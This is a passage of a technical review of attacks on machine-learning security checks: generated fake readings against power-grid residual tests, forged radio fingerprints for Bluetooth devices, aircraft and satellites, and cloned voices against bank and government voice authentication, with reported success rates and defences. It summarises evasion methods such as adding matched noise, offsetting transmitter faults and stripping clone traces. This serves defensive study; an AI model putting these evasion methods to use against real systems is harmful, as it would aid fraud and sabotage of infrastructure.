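Now suppose a generator learns to reconstruct readings z from some input c, such as a short code or a few of the channels. If its training minimises the squared error, the best it can do is output the average of all readings compatible with that input:

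G(c) = E[z | c] = E[Hx | c] + E[e | c]

Any noise that the generator cannot predict from c averages out to zero. The first term fits the grid equations, so S removes it, and the residual of the fake is S·E[e | c]. The total variance of the noise has two parts:

Var(e) = Var(E[e | c]) + E[Var(e | c)]

The generator reproduces only the first part. Unless c is enough to predict all the noise, the fake's residuals vary less than genuine ones.

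In the three-line example, such a generator would report flows very close to 50, 40 and 10, with a mismatch near zero. One small mismatch doesn't show that readings were generated, because genuine readings sometimes agree by chance, but hundreds of genuine readings are very unlikely to all agree so closely. The 118-bus grid in the study had 591 measurements and 235 state variables, so for genuine readings J should average 356 and vary by about 27 either way. For the generated readings, the median J was between 8 and 16.

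The defence is a two-sided test, which adds a second threshold and raises an alarm if J is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of its values in normal operation. Liu, Wu and Liu tried it on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids against three learned attacks, one of which they had published. It caught 89% to 93% of the fake measurements on the smaller grid and 99% on the larger. The standard test caught at most 5%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Both tests had false-alarm rates between 4% and 4.5%, or about a dozen false alarms a day if a control centre ran the estimation every five minutes.

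The team trained three common types of anomaly detector on normal residuals, but they flagged the fakes at most slightly more often than genuine readings. Such detectors flag data far from the typical case, and the fakes, which lack the usual noise, are closer to it than real readings are. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked residuals did learn to distinguish them.

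A badly trained generator makes errors that increase the residuals. An attacker might therefore try to stop training when these errors roughly replace the missing noise. Liu, Wu and Liu tested this by following two of the attacks through training on the 14-bus grid. At the most favourable point for the attacker, the two-sided test still detected 61% of the fakes from one attack and 66% from the other, because J varied widely between fakes. By the time the standard test had stopped detecting the fakes, the two-sided test detected at least 73% of them.

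The results depend on the type of noise. The next table gives results for one attack, an autoencoder on the 14-bus grid, retrained under each type. Laplace and Student-t noise produce large errors more often than Gaussian noise does. Correlated noise affects several meters together.

| Meter noise | Recall, standard test | Recall, two-sided test | Recall, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
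| Uniform | 5.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Laplace | 4.6% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Student-t | 4.3% | 75.6% | 98.9% |
| Correlated | 5.0% | 70.4% | 98.8% |

Correlated noise is probably hardest for the two-sided test because J then varies more in normal operation, which pushes the two thresholds apart. The generator may also predict part of one meter's noise from another's. With its textbook threshold, the standard test flagged 22% of normal readings under correlated noise. The two-sided test, which takes its thresholds from normal data, flagged between 4% and 6.5% under all four kinds of non-Gaussian noise. The classifier did best, but its false-alarm rate was higher, at 6% to 10%, and an operator who has never been attacked has no real examples of attacks to train it on.

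### How far the two-sided test reaches

Liu, Wu and Liu leave adaptive attackers to future work. The obvious response to the test is to add artificial noise to the generated readings, as the attacker who learned a simple plant's gain did in the study by Khojasteh and colleagues. The noise would need roughly the right standard deviation. With independent Gaussian noise on the 118-bus grid, the test would still catch about four fakes in five if the standard deviation were 10% too low, but only about one in eight if it were 3% too low. On the 14-bus grid, it would catch only about one in eight even at 10% too low.

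An attacker with thousands of past readings could perhaps estimate the noise that closely, though they would have to separate it from real changes in demand. If the meters' errors are correlated, the artificial noise may also have to reproduce the correlations. A defender who fingerprinted each sensor's noise could test for more than its total amount. So the two-sided test makes the attack harder, but probably not much harder for an attacker who knows about it.

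The test also assumes that the attacker replaces the readings. The 300-bus attack instead adds changes to the real readings, which keep their noise. Islam and colleagues prove, for a linear approximation of the grid, that a change independent of the noise cannot lower J on average. Such a change leaves the average the same if it fits the grid equations exactly and raises it otherwise. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for tampered training data, and had already suggested testing whether the variance of residuals is too low or too high.

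The lower threshold should therefore do little against the 300-bus attack. The two-sided test might even catch fewer of the attack's fakes than the standard test, because half of its permitted false alarms are allotted to small residuals, which requires a higher upper threshold. These are inferences, because the generator in this attack takes the current noisy readings as input, so its changes may depend on the noise, and the proof does not cover that case.

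Nobody appears to have tested the two together. The papers came out in October and November 2026, and the later one does not cite the earlier. The November paper's residual tests raise alarms only when residuals are large. It does include a version of one attack that the October defence caught, in which a GAN generates whole sets of readings. When the attacker controlled all the sensors, 95.80% of these fakes passed the standard residual test. None passed when the attacker had only partial control, because the generated readings were inconsistent with the real ones.

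The two-sided test works best against an attacker who replaces readings, but this attacker seems to need control of nearly every sensor. An attacker who adds small changes through nine sensors needs much less access and would probably pass the test. Operators who adopt the test will still have to protect the sensors, for example by encrypting the measurements around vulnerable lines, as Chu and colleagues suggest.

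All of these results come from simulations, though some use real demand figures. Razzaque and Hira could not get recordings from working grids because companies treat them as commercially confidential. In the October study, the researchers chose the meter noise, and changing it moved the recall of the two-sided test from nearly 100% to 70%. A grid operator could settle part of the question without attack data by running the test on a year of archived readings. This would show how J behaves with real meters and how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause. The test would add little computation, since state estimation already produces J and the extra comparison takes less than a millionth of a second.

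## Radio fingerprints of wireless devices, aircraft and satellites

Encrypting sensor readings would help to protect a power grid, but Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) explain in *To See or Not to See* that cryptography can require more power or storage than small wireless devices have. Aircraft broadcast their positions without cryptographic protection, and many satellites also send data without it. Researchers have proposed that receivers instead recognise each transmitter by its radio fingerprint, the slight faults its hardware leaves in the signal. This is similar to identifying sensors in plants by their noise. But anyone within range can record a radio signal, so an attacker can collect a large sample without breaking into anything.

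### How hardware faults mark a signal

A receiver records a radio wave as two streams of numbers, called I and Q, which together give the wave's strength and phase at each moment. On a plot of I against Q, an ideal Bluetooth signal moves around a circle, in one direction for a 1 and in the other for a 0. Real transmitters have faults that distort this plot but are usually too small to affect the message. An oscillator that runs slightly fast or slow makes the plot rotate, unequal amplification of I and Q turns the circle into an ellipse, and a stray constant voltage moves its centre.

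*The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Aziz, Huso and colleagues, 2026) traces radio fingerprinting to a 1993 paper on telling radars apart. Early methods measured the signal during the brief moment when a transmitter switches on. Later ones calculated chosen features of the whole signal, such as its frequency error. Since 2018, most researchers have trained neural networks directly on the I and Q values. They label recorded signals with the device that sent them, and training adjusts the network until it matches most signals to the right device.

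Other systems learn to convert each signal into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for signals from the same transmitter. The receiver compares a new message's list with stored examples and can enrol a new transmitter without retraining.

### Aircraft, satellites and the state of deployment

Since 2020, most airliners in European airspace have had to carry ADS-B, a system that regularly broadcasts the aircraft's position, speed and identity. Each message contains a 24-bit address that anyone can copy. *Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for Aircraft Identification* (Louwen, 2022) proposes fingerprints as an extra check because they would leave the protocol open and unchanged.

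The case for checking at the receiver is even stronger for satellites, because operators can rarely replace hardware in orbit. However, *Sticky Fingers* (2024) points out that their signals cross hundreds of kilometres of atmosphere, and the resulting distortion can hide the transmitter's faults.

These systems are still mostly research prototypes. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Space Agency has funded a study of satellite applications and that the US defence research agency DARPA contracted a company for fingerprinting work in 2021. Aziz and colleagues still treat dependable use outside the laboratory as a goal. Many tests have also been easier than real service. LoRa, a radio standard for low-power sensors, can reach thousands of metres, but Feng and Sehatbakhsh mention a study that tested it in a room of about 200 square metres. They also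 found that only a few radio fingerprinting studies considered an attacker who imitates a device.

### The device or its surroundings

The receiver never sees the transmitter's faults alone. What arrives is

received signal = h ∗ F(s) + noise

where s is the ideal signal for the message and F adds the transmitter's faults. The channel h is the path through the air, including echoes from walls and other objects, and the sign ∗ means that each echo adds a delayed, weaker copy. If every device stays in one place while engineers collect training data, h identifies the device as well as F does. A network trained to assign signals correctly will use both.

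Aziz and colleagues report that early neural networks often exceeded 99% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same place, day and receiver. Accuracy fell sharply when the channel changed.

Louwen found the same problem in signals from real aircraft, recorded with a cheap receiver in Delft. Within one 24-hour period, the model identified the sender of 88% of ADS-B messages when there were 25 aircraft and 70% when there were 200. These figures are probably too high because Louwen split the messages at random, so of two messages sent moments apart, one could fall into the training set and the other into the test set. When the training and test messages came from different months, the change in conditions strongly affected accuracy. When Louwen left the aircraft's address in the input, accuracy exceeded 99%, because the model could use the address instead of the radio fingerprint.

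Other aircraft studies that Louwen lists reached between 41.7% and 100%, and most did not report whether they had tested on a different day. A 2013 survey, *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol*, considered fingerprinting very unlikely to work for ADS-B, because earlier experiments had used stationary devices no more than 15 metres away. Louwen's results are more encouraging, but they do not establish that the model recognises the transponder itself.

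Confusion between legitimate devices also helps attackers. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a laboratory test with six software-defined radios, which are computer-controlled general-purpose radios. Four were enrolled transmitters, one was the receiver and one belonged to the attacker. The neural network reached 99.95% accuracy in training. Two hours later, with the transmitters in new positions, it misclassified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases. When the attacker replayed recordings of the enrolled devices, the attack's reported success rate was 95.96%.

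The network did much better when every device sent the same fixed message, recognising the four devices reliably at other times and places. But when the attacker sent that message from its own radio, without trying to imitate any device's faults, the network identified 98.06% of the signals as device 4. The researchers conclude that the network had learned a mixture of the device, the receiver's surroundings and the message.

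The success rates are hard to interpret because the network had to assign every signal to one of the four enrolled devices, so it would have accepted any unknown device as one of them. A version that rejected signals when the network's confidence was below 95% gives better evidence. It rejected only about 5% of the attacker's signals in one condition and 21% in the other.

Aziz and colleagues cite experiments in which a device's radio fingerprint changed with temperature, after a restart or after its programmable chip was reloaded. If genuine devices' fingerprints drift, the operator has to enrol several versions of each or accept a looser match, which makes impersonation easier.

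### The impersonator's own faults

In the authentication game, the defender cannot detect a replay once enough observations have leaked, but this assumes that the attacker can deliver them unchanged. A radio attacker who hasn't broken into the receiver must transmit them, which makes this a presentation attack. The attacker's hardware adds its own faults F′, and the signal then travels along a different path h′:

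received forgery = h′ ∗ F′(z) + noise

The attacker has to choose the input z so that F′(z) looks like F(s). A plain recording works poorly as z because it already contains the target's faults, and the attacker's transmitter then adds its own. The recording also contains traces of the attacker's receiver and of the path the signal took to reach it.

Attackers with better hardware can copy a fingerprint more accurately. Smailes and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which an arbitrary waveform generator, a precise and expensive instrument, reproduced signals accurately enough to preserve the fingerprint. Their own satellite fingerprinting system, introduced in *Watch This Space* (2023), was meant to make attacks more expensive, not impossible.

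A generative model can compensate for cheaper hardware. In training, the model produces a signal, a real transmitter sends it, and a receiver records the result. A second model or a distance measure then compares the recording with genuine signals, and the generator changes its output to reduce the difference. It learns to distort the signal so as to offset the transmitter's own distortion.

The attacker can also measure some faults in their own equipment and subtract them. Suppose the target transmits 3,000 hertz above the nominal frequency and the attacker's equipment adds 870 hertz. A forgery set to 3,000 hertz would arrive at 3,870, so the attacker sets it to 2,130. The 870 hertz figure comes from an experiment at 2.4 gigahertz, where it is an error of less than one part in a million. Echoes are harder to cancel, because the attacker usually cannot measure the path to the victim's receiver.

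### Imitating Bluetooth devices without access to the defender

That experiment was part of the most realistic recent attack on small devices. *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) describes a Bluetooth transmitter's faults with eight numbers, including its frequency error, the imbalance between I and Q, and the displacement of the circle's centre. A neural network estimates these numbers from a captured signal, and a fixed formula rebuilds the signal from them and the message. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and captured signals, so nobody needs to know the true faults in advance. The attacker can then combine the target's eight numbers with any message.

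The test used 31 boards of the same model. The attacker had recorded signals from all of them with its own receiver, but had no access to the defender's receiver or classifier. The researchers first fed the fakes directly into the classifier, as in an injection attack. With 12 enrolled devices, the classifier identified more than 97% of the fakes as the intended target, compared with 8% for random guessing. With all 31 enrolled, the success rate fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, compared with 3% for guessing. In the larger set, more devices had similar faults, which also makes genuine devices harder to tell apart.

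Hiding which part of a message the classifier examines gave little protection. When the attacker estimated the hardware faults from the first half of a signal and the classifier used only the second half, the attacker's success fell by 8.5% to 13.7% on average. The same hardware shapes the whole transmission, so either half reveals its faults.

The researchers then transmitted the fakes over a cable and through the air from up to seven metres away. Correcting for the errors that transmission added improved the success rate by up to 20% and brought it close to that of direct injection, though it still fell as the signal weakened. Some of the error may come from the defender's receiver, and an attacker without access to that receiver could not measure its share separately. The uncorrected results may therefore be a fairer guide to what such an attacker could achieve.

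Like the laboratory system with four transmitters, this classifier could not reject a signal, so a fake only had to resemble the target more than it resembled the other enrolled devices. The conditions were also unusually steady. Each device warmed up for six minutes before two minutes of recording, whereas a battery-powered sensor may wake only briefly. The attacker and defender used separate receivers of the same model, so their recordings were probably more alike than they would often be in practice.

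Still, the attack deceived the classifier with only eight numbers, which suggests that the classifier relied on little else. In the authentication game, a source that varies in few ways is easy to imitate. The eight numbers don't include distortion from the power amplifier, so a defender who measured that separately might catch the fakes, at least until the attacker added it to the formula.

### The attack with an accomplice

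In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume a much better-informed attacker. An accomplice at another location has a copy of the defender's classifier and knows how it processes signals. The attacker sends trial forgeries, and the accomplice measures how far each one is from the target. A variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, uses these measurements to improve the next forgery.

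The accomplice hears the attacker over a different path from the defender, so the feedback ought to be misleading. But the defender in this study uses features designed to remove the channel's influence, which give the accomplice nearly the same view. The features come from the strength of the signal at each frequency. On a logarithmic scale, the effect of the channel is simply added to the device's own pattern:

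log|received| = log|device and message| + log|channel|

If the channel weakens every frequency equally, subtracting the average over all frequencies removes its effect. A fingerprint that doesn't depend on location is therefore more useful to honest devices, but also easier to forge from elsewhere. When the defender and accomplice used the raw I and Q values, the attack did no better than chance.

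Xu and colleagues report success rates above 95% in most conditions, but they tested the attack only in simulation, with ten legitimate transmitters that differed only in the imbalance between I and Q. Without a direct path to the receiver, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on one simulated indoor channel. On another indoor channel it succeeded 0.2% of the time, and on a vehicle channel 12.4%. The attack probably failed on these channels because strong echoes weaken some frequencies more than others, and subtracting an average cannot remove that difference. These failures would reassure a defender only if genuine devices still passed under the same conditions, and Xu and colleagues give no figures for that.

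Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried this attack on their real Bluetooth signals. It worked very well when the attacker had both the defender's receiver and classifier, but badly without the classifier. The 95% figure therefore describes what an insider might achieve in favourable conditions.

### Forging a satellite's fingerprint

Smailes and colleagues attacked their own fingerprinting system, SatIQ, which they had trained using a dataset of 1.7 million messages from 66 Iridium communications satellites. SatIQ examines only the header at the start of a message, so an attacker who can forge a header could add any content after it.

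The researchers trained a GAN and passed its forgeries through two real software-defined radios, joined by a cable so that nothing went out over the air. Some tests added a channel emulator between the radios. The attacker needed genuine Iridium messages and suitable equipment, but no access to SatIQ. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine messages as often as it accepts fakes. Random guessing would give 50%.

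| Path to the receiver | Plain replay | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Emulated rural area, direct path | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated dense city, no direct path | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The GAN helped most on the clear rural channel. In the emulated city, where echoes dominated, it did almost no better than replay. It worked equally well with other radios of the same model, so an attacker could train it once and reuse it.

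No operator would want to reject a quarter of genuine messages, but a looser threshold would accept more than a quarter of replays. *Watch This Space* had reported an equal error rate of 12% against replay. The difference, which probably comes from the attacker's equipment and the channel, means that a result against one radio does not reliably predict the result against another.

### Perturbations that only confuse the classifier

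An attacker can also change the classifier's output without imitating another device. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded signals from two groups of ten real LoRa devices and added small, calculated changes to the data just before it entered the classifier. The altered inputs are adversarial examples rather than generative attacks.

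A single change that worked for many signals made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets, even though the attacker had calculated it with different devices and a different network. Ordinary noise of the same strength had far less effect. But this attack only made the classifier give a wrong answer. To make it name a chosen device, Ma and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the classifier and calculated a separate change for each packet. The classifier then named the chosen device for 98.9% of packets when the change had about a third of the signal's power, but for only 21.3% when it had a thousandth.

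They added the changes digitally, so their test left out the effects of the attacker's transmitter and the channel. The changes can also damage the message. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui used a similar method to impersonate Bluetooth devices, they had a success rate of about 63% with full access to the defender's system, but the receiver misread almost 15% of the bits.

Perturbations are a more natural threat to availability. Smailes and colleagues calculated a jamming signal that made SatIQ reject half of the genuine satellite messages with about a thousandth of the messages' power. Random noise needs about half the messages' power for the same effect. Calculating the signal required the details of SatIQ's network, which are public. A ground station that discarded every message with a bad fingerprint would therefore be easier to jam than one without this check.

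### Defences and how far anyone has tested them

Training on signals recorded on several days, in several places and with several receivers makes the network rely less on any one channel. In a doctoral thesis, Quadar reports 92.9% accuracy across days for one design, but 75.2% with 80 devices. Such training makes the check more usable but does little against someone who copies the device's own faults. Some features resist both problems better than others. Albousayri and Hamdaoui found that a classifier using the rate at which the signal's phase changes was both the most accurate in new conditions and the hardest to deceive. They had not redesigned their attack for that feature, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

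A system should also reject unknown transmitters. The confidence threshold in the laboratory test was a weak way to do this, because a network can assign high confidence to a signal unlike anything in its training data. Smailes and colleagues instead used the discriminator from their GAN, which had learned to separate genuine satellite messages from ones that had passed through a software-defined radio. Against replays from the same model of radio, its equal error rate was 0.4%, even for units absent from its training data. Against a different dataset of replays, the rate was 15.9%, while SatIQ achieved 7.7%. Training the discriminator on many kinds of radio might close this gap. The discriminator needs genuine messages from only one transmitter, so it could protect a single satellite. But these figures are for replays, and an adaptive attacker would train a new generator against the finished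 discriminator.

A larger enrolment sample also helps. SatIQ's equal error rate on the replay dataset fell from 18.8% with one stored example to 7.7% with 16. However, if SatIQ updated these examples automatically, an attacker could use a short series of crafted messages to shift them until the system accepted the attacker's transmitter. Smailes and colleagues demonstrated this attack on recorded data and suggest that operators should control when updates happen.

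**Several receivers.** A forger can shape a signal for the path to one receiver, but others receive it over different paths and at different times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if an aircraft claims to be 60 kilometres from one receiver and 30 from another, its message should reach the nearer one 100 microseconds earlier. A forger with one transmitter on the ground will usually produce a different delay, however well the signal copies the aircraft's fingerprint. Baege, Schaller and colleagues, in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, built a timing check into the OpenSky Network, which collects aircraft signals from many contributors. The check processed eight months of data faster than real time and found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. This approach is much closer to operational use than aircraft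 fingerprinting, but it tests where a message came from, not who sent it. It also needs several receivers with accurate clocks, and inside a building the delays would be only billionths of a second.

Xu and colleagues suggest that legitimate transmitters could add small distortions that only the intended receiver can recognise, much like a physical watermark in an industrial plant. An eavesdropper could learn a fixed distortion along with the hardware's faults. Changing the distortion with every message would require a shared secret, which the two sides could use to authenticate the message itself.

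*ADS-B Auth* (Moskowitz, 2026) proposes a cryptographic check for aircraft broadcasts. The security of such a check doesn't depend on whether an attacker can copy a radio's hardware faults. A fingerprint could still help if someone stole a device's key, because they would also have to forge the fingerprint when using the key from another radio. A mismatch could prompt an investigation without blocking the message, so a weak jamming signal could not silence the genuine device by causing a mismatch.

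## Voice authentication at banks and government services

Voices are easy to record, and some systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Suppliers of voice authentication therefore often combine two models. A speaker verifier checks whose voice is on the line, and a countermeasure checks whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Two models and one decision

The verifier turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train it to give similar vectors for recordings of the same person, whatever the words. Let e be the vector that a bank stored when a customer enrolled, and t the vector from a new call. Many systems compare them by the cosine of the angle between them:

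score = (e · t) / (‖e‖ × ‖t‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Services Australia tells callers that a voiceprint still works if they have a cold, their accent has changed or there is background noise. A threshold loose enough to allow for this also accepts a clone that differs from the enrolled voice by a similar amount. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) tested 474 fakes on five verifiers, which accepted between 60% and 99.8% of them.

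The countermeasure learns from labelled examples of human and machine speech to detect traces of a generator in the audio, regardless of who is speaking. If the user must say a random phrase, a third program transcribes the response and checks the words.

The caller gets in only by passing every check. An impostor who speaks normally passes the countermeasure but fails the verifier, and a clone that fools the verifier may still be caught by the countermeasure. If the verifier accepts 86% of clones, the countermeasure accepts 3% and their errors are independent, about 2.6% of clones pass both. Genuine callers also have to pass both, so if each model wrongly rejects 3% of them, the bank turns away almost 6%.

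Amazon's Voice ID, a service for call centres, scored the speaker match and the risk of a fake voice separately. Customers set a threshold between 0 and 100 for the speaker match, according to *AuthenticationConfiguration*, a technical reference from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes a second score, on the same scale, for the likelihood that the voice was fake.

### What a telephone line removes

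A banking app can send a voice recording to the bank's server intact, but a telephone carrier typically samples sound only 8,000 times a second, which cannot capture any frequency above 4,000 hertz. Compression then alters what remains. Services Australia says its system can detect parts of a voice that the human ear doesn't, but these cannot be frequencies too high for people to hear, because the phone line cuts off far below the limit of human hearing.

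Only eight of the 14 countermeasures that Kassis and Hengartner studied worked well enough over the phone to be worth testing there. Seven of these let through 1.9% to 3.2% of the fakes in the app setting, but 8% to 14% over the phone. The eighth, which the researchers call WAV2VEC, did slightly better over the phone. Its developers had designed it for telephone audio and trained it on recordings with added noise.

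### The tests of 2023

In February 2023, Vice published *How I broke into a bank account with an AI-generated voice*, which Kassis and Hengartner cite as a warning. The Guardian's test of the Centrelink line followed in March. The AI Incident Database quotes the newspaper's description of a "serious security flaw" in a system that the government used for millions of people. Services Australia maintained that the system was secure. Cyber Daily quoted the agency's reply at the time, which said that the technology detects what the human ear doesn't. As of November 2026, the agency's website still repeats that reply almost word for word.

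A single successful break-in doesn't show how often an attack works. Kassis and Hengartner measured the success rate of their attack against systems with a countermeasure that detects generated speech. The attack starts with an ordinary voice clone and removes the traces that reveal it as generated. For example, the pauses in generated speech are often completely silent, whereas a recording of a person contains faint sounds from the mouth and the microphone. The countermeasures all depend on similar traces, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one a bank uses or practise on it. The processing takes about four seconds, which is fast enough to answer a request for a random phrase during the call.

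The researchers listened to a few thousand fakes from a public collection and kept 474, imitating 48 speakers, that they judged good enough to fool a person. This selection favours the attacker, but the generators date from 2019 or earlier, and a present-day attacker would have better ones. The table shows the share of fakes that each countermeasure accepted in a single attempt, before and after the researchers removed the traces.

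| Countermeasure | App, ordinary fakes | App, traces removed | Phone, ordinary fakes | Phone, traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 1.9% | 65.8% | 11.0% | 32.5% |
| SSNET | 2.7% | 61.8% | 13.8% | 57.5% |
| AASIST | 2.3% | 24.9% | 8.7% | 26.5% |
| RES2NET | 3.0% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 30.7% |
| RAWGAT | 3.2% | 12.0% | 8.1% | 22.2% |
| WAV2VEC | 1.9% | 11.6% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

The fake also has to pass the verifier and the check on the words to get into an account. Kassis and Hengartner calculated the chance of success within six attempts in the app setting for each pairing of a countermeasure and a verifier. The chance ranged from 9.6% to 99%, compared with 0% to 22% for ordinary fakes. With WAV2VEC as the countermeasure, it ranged from 16% to 43%, depending on the verifier.

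The widely quoted 99% is therefore the result for the weakest pairing, and it is a calculation from single attempts. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the formula for six is

1 − (1 − p)⁶

which assumes that each attempt is independent. For the weakest pairing, p is about 57%. For WAV2VEC with Amazon's verifier, it is about 3%, which gives 16% after six attempts. But if a victim's clone has a fault that the countermeasure always detects, trying again won't help. The true chance for that pairing probably lies somewhere between 3% and 16%. Kassis and Hengartner defend their assumption by pointing out that an attacker can make new clones with other generators and other recordings.

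Amazon's service had no countermeasure during the study and accepted 65% of the modified fakes. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their results. In a later test of the service, a single attempt succeeded 10% of the time, and repeated attempts within 30 seconds succeeded over 40% of the time, according to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*. The drop from 65% to 10% suggests that the countermeasure was active and helped, but not enough to protect a bank that allows several tries.

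The obvious defences did not work well. Cutting out the pauses blocked one of the attacker's tricks but also removed evidence that the countermeasure used, and its equal error rate rose to 24%. A countermeasure that discarded everything above 4,000 hertz accepted 0.6% of ordinary fakes but 11% of the modified ones. WAV2VEC over the phone gave the best result, at 6%. Kassis and Hengartner therefore suggest that banking apps could degrade recordings as a phone line does before checking them. Transmission can hide some of the attacker's changes as well as the generator's faults, so it may help a countermeasure that can work with poor sound.

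### Unfamiliar speech generators

A countermeasure learns to recognise the faults of the generators in its training data, but a new generator may have different faults. The ASVspoof challenges, which compare countermeasures, test for this problem. In the latest edition, ASVspoof 5, the training fakes come from eight text-to-speech systems, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The evaluation uses 16 attacks, including two types absent from the training set. One type converts one person's speech into another's voice, and the other adds changes designed to mislead the detector. The organisers also compressed the recordings in various ways to imitate transmission and storage.

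*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) states that detectors still generalise poorly and tend to overfit, learning peculiarities of their training data. Still, a new generator doesn't always defeat a detector. The ordinary fakes in the 2023 study also came from generators absent from the training data of most of the detectors, which accepted only 2% to 4% of them in the app setting. But those fakes belonged to the same collection as the training data, so the recordings were probably similar in other ways.

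Real calls vary far more than laboratory recordings. Researchers have begun to build tests from speech outside the laboratory, such as *ML-ITW* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) presents an attack on voice authentication systems that have countermeasures, and it requires no knowledge of the systems' internals.

A bank can't infer from a benchmark score how many fakes its own phone line would accept, because the score depends on the benchmark's mix of generators, languages and recording conditions. To find out, the bank would have to send clones from current generators through its own phone system and repeat the test as new generators appear. It would also have to count false alarms on genuine calls. Suppose a line receives a million calls a month, including 100 clones. A countermeasure that catches 90 of the clones and wrongly flags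 1% of genuine callers would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged calls would be fake.

### Who still accepts a voice in 2026

Services Australia still accepts a caller's voice as proof of identity for both Centrelink and Child Support. The Australian Taxation Office does too, and callers who decline to use voice authentication have to answer a series of questions on every call.

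Banks offer similar services. In February 2026, Lloyds Bank told customers on its website that with Voice ID "only you will be able to access your bank account information using your voice". Halifax can also verify callers by voice, though not every customer can use the service, according to an undated decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. In August 2026, the Australian bank Beyond Bank was still comparing copying a voiceprint to imitating a fingerprint on its website (*Introducing Voice ID*). Some institutions have only just started using voice authentication. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a US lender, announced a voice check for the beginning of 2026 in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*, citing mainly speed and convenience.

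The undated bank pages are weaker evidence that a service is still offered than the page Services Australia updated in November, because a page can stay online after the service has ended. None of these statements gives an error rate against cloned voices.

The clearest withdrawals have come from suppliers. AWS ended Voice ID on 20 May 2026 "after careful consideration", without citing cloned voices or any other specific reason. *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (Biometric Update, 2025) quotes a consultant who blamed a lack of expertise and investment at Amazon. Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, another supplier. ValidSoft, a competitor, writes that Microsoft has also announced the end of its Nuance Gatekeeper voice products. Nuance supplied the Centrelink system that the Guardian tested, so Services Australia may have to decide whether to replace it.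 These withdrawals are poor evidence that banks have given up on voice authentication, since a bank can switch suppliers and keep the check.

Security questions, the usual alternative to voice authentication, are also weak. The US Social Security Administration stated in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that identifying questions asked by telephone were "no longer enough to prevent fraud". About 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved someone calling to change the bank details. Questions can also shut out the real customer. In New Zealand, an older customer failed a bank's questions in August 2025 and lost access to online banking (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer*, 2026).

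### Fooling a person instead of a model

Many frauds that use cloned voices don't involve voice authentication. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. A caller who sounded like a lawyer the chairman knew then confirmed the request, and emails supplied the account details, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The chairman had the finance department send €95 million abroad, of which about €36 million is still missing, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The clone had to convince one person who already had reason to expect the call, so the fraud provides no evidence about how well speaker verifiers or countermeasures work.

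Changes that help a fake voice deceive a model can make it less convincing to people. Kassis and Hengartner asked 20 online participants whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. Participants answered "different" for 18% of pairs in which both recordings were genuine and from the same person. This rose to 30% when one recording was an ordinary fake, and to 50% when the researchers had removed the traces that countermeasures use to detect fakes. They describe 50% as no better than guessing, but participants could also answer "not sure", and the rate for genuine pairs was much lower. The study was small and used only six speakers, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference.

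The defences also depend on who places the call. The tax office's app now lets people confirm during a call that they are speaking to the real ATO, which protects the person who answers the phone. A countermeasure on the agency's own line protects the agency from fake callers, so it could not have helped at Fideuram, where the fraudsters called the victim.

### Voice as one signal among several

Banks also profile how customers type, move a mouse or hold a phone. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate behaviour too, including an ordinary typing pace. A program that types at a human pace may pass a check for automated logins, but that isn't enough to match one customer's habits, such as the delays between certain pairs of keys. To imitate those, an attacker would need a sample of the customer's typing, which is much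 harder to find online than a recording of their voice. Malware on the customer's computer could record a sample, though, and might also collect the password.

Santander combines its voice check with a check on the caller's phone number, according to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*. A cloned voice alone is therefore not enough to pass, but callers can also fake their numbers. If the bank relies on the displayed number, the combination is weaker than it looks. Hengartner recommends that companies relying on voice alone consider additional or stronger checks, while Kassis says that voice is still better than no extra security.

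The value of a voice match as evidence depends on the share of fraudsters who use clones. Suppose a verifier accepts 97% of genuine callers, 60% of clones and 0.1% of impostors who use their own voices. If no fraudster uses a clone, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 970. If one fraudster in ten uses a clone, the factor falls to about 16, and if all of them do, it falls to about 1.6. A good countermeasure against clones would raise the last two figures.

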